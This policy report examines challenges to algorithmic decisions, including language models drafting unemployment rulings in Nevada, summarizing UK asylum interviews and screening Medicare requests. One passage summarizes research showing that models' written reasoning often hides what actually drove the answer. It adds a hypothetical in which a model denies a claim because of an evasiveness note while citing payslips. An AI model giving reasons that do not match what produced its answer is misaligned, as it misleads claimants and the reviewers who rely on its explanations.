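- **Denying or playing down harm.** Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of home care under its formula, when nearly half had lost them.
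- **Restricting challenges.** Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York. It lost that argument.
- **Defending the tool.** Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called the algorithm that graded school-leavers in 2020 "robust" and "dependable".
- **Keeping it secret.** The insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what plaintiffs could learn about an algorithm that they blamed for denials of coverage.
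- **Conceding little, or late.** Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider review of its formula.

UnitedHealth also said that its tool only advised human decision-makers. If a law covers only fully automated decisions, an organization can avoid it by showing that a person took part. Article 86 and Colorado's new law are harder to avoid this way, although under both, the parties can still dispute how much the tool influenced the decision.

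The British grading dispute ended within the year because the harm was immediate, students knew whom to blame, and the government could easily use teachers' assessments instead. Stanford University's dispute over an algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccines ended just as quickly for similar reasons. In both cases, public pressure and a workable replacement seem to have mattered more than a formal right to an explanation.

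The study draws on news reports, incident records and earlier research, so it mostly captures disputes that became public. It was designed to find a wide range of responses and did not measure how common each one is. It also didn't compare similar disputes with and without a legal right to explanation or review, the comparison that would best show whether such a right helps.

They advise people who win a challenge to treat enforcement as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure. Amazon, for example, continued a contested practice while it appealed a fine. Even a prompt correction may help only the person who complained, since neither Article 22 nor Article 86 requires an organization to reopen its decisions about other people when one challenge succeeds.

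## When a language model makes or drafts the decision

Most of the tools that courts and tribunals have examined add up points or apply rules that somebody wrote. Agencies now also use language models, software that reads and writes ordinary text, for work that needed an official a few years ago, such as summarizing an interview or drafting a ruling. In the three programs below, a person still has to approve a refusal. Someone who wants to challenge the refusal needs to know how carefully the approver reviewed the case and whether the written reasons are the real ones.

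### Three programs in use

| | What the software does | Who decides | What a person can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Drafts a ruling from the hearing and documents | An appeals referee | Go to the agency's Board of Review, then to court |
| UK asylum claims | Summarizes interviews and country policy | A Home Office caseworker | Appeal to an independent tribunal |
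| Medicare treatment requests in six states (WISeR) | Helps companies assess the request | The company, with a clinician's review before a medical denial | Have the doctor resubmit, or get the treatment and appeal the unpaid claim |

Nevada's employment agency began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Appeal hearings take place over Zoom, and Google's AI compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to check. Officials told Gizmodo that writing a decision could take five minutes in some cases instead of several hours. The state had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits*.

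In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The Nevada Independent reported that the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both faults. Low accuracy delayed the launch, but the agency was rolling out the $2.6 million tool by March 2026, according to AP (2026).

The contract required a 90 percent success rate, which Carson Now says meant that state workers had to judge nine in ten decisions correct. If the tool drafted 40,000 decisions at that rate, 4,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught three-quarters of them, 1,000 wrong decisions would still go out, each with a referee's signature.

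According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two tools built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One has answered caseworkers' questions about country policy since July 2025, and the other has summarized asylum interviews since April 2026. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the summary tool aids casework and cannot decide a claim (Norris, 2026, in *Asylum*). According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law news service, both tools can affect a decision without making it, because they write new text for the caseworker to consider.

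Suppose an asylum applicant says in both his interview and his written statement that police detained him twice, but a language model's summary of the interview mentions only one detention. The caseworker refuses the claim partly because his accounts are "inconsistent". The interview transcript would show that they match, but he and his lawyer may not realize that the inconsistency came from the summary.

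Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers older Americans, began a program called WISeR in January 2026. The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has hired six technology companies to review requests for treatments such as steroid injections and nerve stimulators. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS describes the software as "enhanced technology", which could include older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, notes that little is known about how the algorithms work.

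CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* promises that a human clinician will review every denial. Software can approve requests without human review, and CMS hopes it often will. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the document launching the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

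The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. If Medicare typically pays $8,000 for a procedure, a company's 25 percent share for denying it is $2,000 before adjustments. The company gets nothing if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days, and it has to return the money if a claims appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can remove an inaccurate company from the program. But low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that EFF obtained, which would leave at least $1,800 in this example. A company therefore makes money from a wrong denial as long as nobody gets it reversed and CMS keeps the company in the program.

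An advance refusal can be difficult to reverse. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a formal appeal is available only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and submits a claim. Before treatment, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk an $8,000 bill has to rely on her doctor to resubmit the request.

### Fluent reasons and the real ones

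A point scale gives the same total for the same answers every time, and the points added for each answer explain the total. Daniel Reyes's lawyer could dispute a missed court date because she could see that the tool added 0.8 for it. A language model has no such weight for her to look up, because it calculates its output from billions of numbers. It can write reasons for its answer, but it generates them the same way, and they may not describe what produced the answer.

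In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may do better, and results from exam questions may not carry over to benefit claims.

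If the same thing happened in an unemployment appeal, the claimant would find it hard to detect. Suppose her file contains a call-center note that she "sounded evasive". The model recommends denial because of the note, but writes that her payslips don't support the dates she gave. She could find better payslips and still lose because of the note.

People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons, which is partly why Kleinberg and colleagues favored software. Language models have some of the same problem, but an investigator can still delete the note and run the file again to see whether the decision changes. That test wouldn't work with a referee, who would remember the note.

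The rerun is harder to interpret than it was for Reyes, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked three models who should win in 500 disputes drawn from real cases, repeating each question word for word with the models' randomness set as low as possible. GPT-4o gave conflicting answers to roughly four questions in ten, and Claude 3.5, the most stable of the three, to about one in ten. Litigated disputes are probably more evenly balanced than most benefit claims, and models have improved a great deal since, although the Home Office was still using GPT-4o in June 2026.

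If a model's answers vary, one rerun proves little. Suppose it recommends approval in 60 percent of runs on the file as it stands, and in 80 percent once someone removes the note. With 25 runs of each version, we would expect about 15 approvals with the note and 20 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each, we would expect about 60 and 80, which would be strong evidence that the note mattered. Stewart's proposed right to test a system allows 50 tests per decision, plenty for a point scale but too few here.

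The model may also have changed by the time anyone tests it. EIN reported that asylum appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025. Suppliers often replace their models faster than that. If the agency rents the model, by the time the tribunal hears the case the supplier may have retired the version that wrote the summary. A rerun would then test only the new version.

### Will the reviewer notice?

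The Home Office tried both tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes them as ways to save caseworkers time. EIN reports that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes a case. But technical specialists had checked every summary before caseworkers used it and had removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even so, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

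Specialists sensibly checked every summary, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the bad ones. At the pilot's rates, summarizing 1,000 cases would save about 383 hours and produce 90 faulty summaries. Unless specialists keep checking every summary, caseworkers will have to find the faults themselves. The surest way to do that is to read the whole transcript, but the summaries were meant to spare them that reading.

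A small trial with doctors suggests that reviewers miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the physicians got sound advice on every case and scored about 85 percent on average. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73 percent. All 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

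Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County did better when their system displayed wrong scores, probably because they had other information about the family. Nevada's referees are in a similar position if they have heard the witnesses themselves. Medicare's clinicians start from the file, so they may depend more on the software's analysis of it. A doctor who disagrees with a denial can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition, and the conversation may provide information missing from the file.

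Speed is the main worry in Nevada. Okemwa quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who argued that the state would save the time it hoped for only "if the review is very cursory". That may be too strong, because even with a careful review, a draft could save the time a referee spends typing up a decision she has already made. But a referee who drafts her own findings has to go back to the evidence for each one, and may notice when there is none. She can agree with a finished draft without checking the evidence.

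### What language models could do for the person appealing

An unemployed person who waits a year for a correct decision on her appeal may have lost her home by then, so clearing Nevada's backlog would help claimants even if the decisions were no more accurate. The state also hopes to apply the law more consistently, according to its description of the project published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs.

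That hope has some experimental support. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to American federal judges. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant was, while GPT-4o followed precedent. Whether that is an improvement depends on the case, since sympathy sometimes leads a judge to notice that a rule has produced an absurd result. The experiment also covered only one case, and a model that follows precedent on average can still vary from run to run.

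A model can also write reasons for every decision. The Fifth Circuit thought this too great a burden for Harris County's bail judges, but that objection is much weaker if a draft takes seconds. The reasons may still not reach the people affected. WISeR's rules require a detailed explanation with each refusal. Hanson reports that in February 2026, CMS told the Arizona contractor it had learned that "no prior authorization determination letters had been sent". The company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, but patients and doctors had still gone without the notice they needed to respond. In March, CMS wrote to the Washington contractor about complaints of blank or incomplete letters.

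The most promising use of language models may be to help people appeal. Ana Ruiz could give a model the nurse's form and her doctor's notes and ask where they differ. It would probably find the wrong tick, explain which rule the tick affected and draft her appeal. An asylum applicant's lawyer could use one to compare a refusal letter with a four-hour transcript. This would help with the searching and writing that made appeals so hard for people in Idaho. But Ruiz would first need to get the form, and an invented legal citation could damage a good case. No trial appears to have measured whether people who prepare appeals this way win more often.

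### Keeping the file and the model

The earlier disputes suggest several rules for agencies that use these systems, and the best supported is to keep a record of exactly what went into each decision. Colorado's benefits system lacked such a record, which made its mistakes hard to trace. In Idaho, participants could show what was wrong with their budget tool once they had its data.

For a language model, the record has to include more than the applicant's form. Someone trying to reproduce the result would need:

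- the documents the model received, including any policy pages that a search tool found for it;
- the agency's instructions to the model;
- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the draft it produced, as well as the decision that the official signed.

The need to keep the model's version and instructions is an inference from how the technology works, since no court case described so far has depended on them. WISeR companies must retain and share the documents that support a decision if someone appeals. This requirement plainly covers medical records, but less clearly covers the software's output or the version that produced it.

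In a memo of December 3, 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The memo also addresses arrangements in which the model's supplier stores no prompts or outputs. It creates no new legal duty and concerns companies rather than benefits offices. But an agency would find it awkward to argue that keeping such records is impractical when prosecutors are asking private firms about theirs.

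### Letting people change the file

There is less evidence for the value of letting people test changed inputs. Glenn Rodríguez worked out the effect of question 19 by comparing prisoners' forms, and Stewart's survey found that challengers without evidence usually lost. But no agency appears to have given affected people a general right to rerun a decision, so nobody knows how many would use it or win because of it.

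WISeR comes closest, perhaps by accident. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, with different documents each time, and should normally get an answer within three days. If the company refuses a nerve stimulator and then approves it after she adds a record of failed physical therapy, she learns what was missing. The company pays for each review and earns nothing extra for refusing again, so it has a reason to get the answer right the first time.

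Resubmitting a request is still a poor substitute for a proper test. Each resubmission may go to a different clinician, so the new document may not be the reason for a new answer. The patient also depends on a doctor with time to keep trying. Doctors may also learn which phrases get requests approved, whether or not those phrases describe the patient accurately. Nevada and the Home Office do not appear to offer anything comparable. Both could run a disputed file many times with and without the disputed fact, at little cost, and give the person the results.

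### Reviewers who can say no

There is good evidence that reviewers need the power to change a result. Idaho's staff raised most of the budgets they reconsidered, while its hearing officers had no power to raise any. Nevada's referees and the Home Office's caseworkers formally have that power. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) summarizes EFF's concern that clinicians may lack the time and authority to override the software. CMS answers that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. Both could be right, since a clinician short of time can make every decision but examine few of them.

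The evidence about time is weaker. Child welfare teams had much longer than bail judges and seemed to exercise better judgment, but they also had better information, and no study has separated the effects of time and information. An agency could test the effect of time at little expense by planting errors in a few drafts, such as a wrong date or a missing document, and counting how many its reviewers catch in five minutes and in thirty. It would have to remove the errors before issuing any decisions. If reviewers caught 90 percent in thirty minutes and 40 percent in five, the agency would know how many more errors it misses by shortening reviews.

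The case for requiring officials to give reasons for overrides rests mostly on inference. The New York bail figures show that recording recommendations lets auditors find patterns in how officials depart from them, but Kentucky's experience shows that a judge can satisfy a rule requiring reasons with two words. When a language model drafts the decision, an override may also be hard to see. A referee who changes a draft denial to an approval has clearly overridden it, but deleting a finding about the claimant's honesty may matter just as much, even if the result stays the same. Keeping both the draft and the final decision would let an auditor compare them.

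A rule that covers only overrides also makes agreement the easier choice. TechSpot reports that in Nevada, if a referee disagrees with the draft, staff revise it and the agency investigates what happened. The investigation could improve the tool, but it could also make a busy referee reluctant to disagree over something small. The agency could reduce that pressure by also asking referees to explain why they accepted a random sample of drafts, citing the evidence for each main finding.

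### Noticing a pattern of reversals

The unpublished rulings against Robodebt and the fraud appeals Michigan lost are strong evidence that agencies will not reliably correct a general fault even when individuals keep winning their appeals. This evidence supports a rule that repeated reversals trigger a wider review, though Australia's version is too new to show whether it works.

WISeR has part of such a rule. CMS requires companies to report data on their decisions, which may include how often they reverse their own first refusals, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The agency also acted on complaints quickly, unlike the department behind Robodebt. Less than three months after the program began, CMS told Virtix, the Washington contractor, that it had questions about the company's "denial patterns". According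 to EFF, Virtix had refused more requests than it approved in that period.

But warning a company does not reopen the cases it has already refused. Hanson notes that the letters also do not show whether patients lost care they needed. When Think Global Health contacted the six companies for more information, only one answered in any depth, and it suggested asking CMS for the overall refusal rates.

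At the Home Office, the main difficulty would be linking reversals to the tool. Suppose the tribunal overturns 1,000 of 2,000 refusals in which the caseworker used the tool's summary, and 880 of 2,000 in which the caseworker did not. That gap of 6 percentage points would be a good reason to investigate, but nobody could see it unless each file recorded whether the caseworker had used the tool. The ministry has not been especially cautious so far. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, it confirmed that it did not follow the principles in the government's own AI Playbook.

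Correcting the error for everyone could also be harder than it was in Australia, where every averaged debt had the same flaw. A language model might leave out a detention in one summary and a date in another, with no rule connecting the omissions. Somebody would have to compare every summary with its transcript. Caseworkers could hardly do that for tens of thousands of files, but a newer model could compare them first and flag the differences for a person to check, if the Home Office had kept the summaries.
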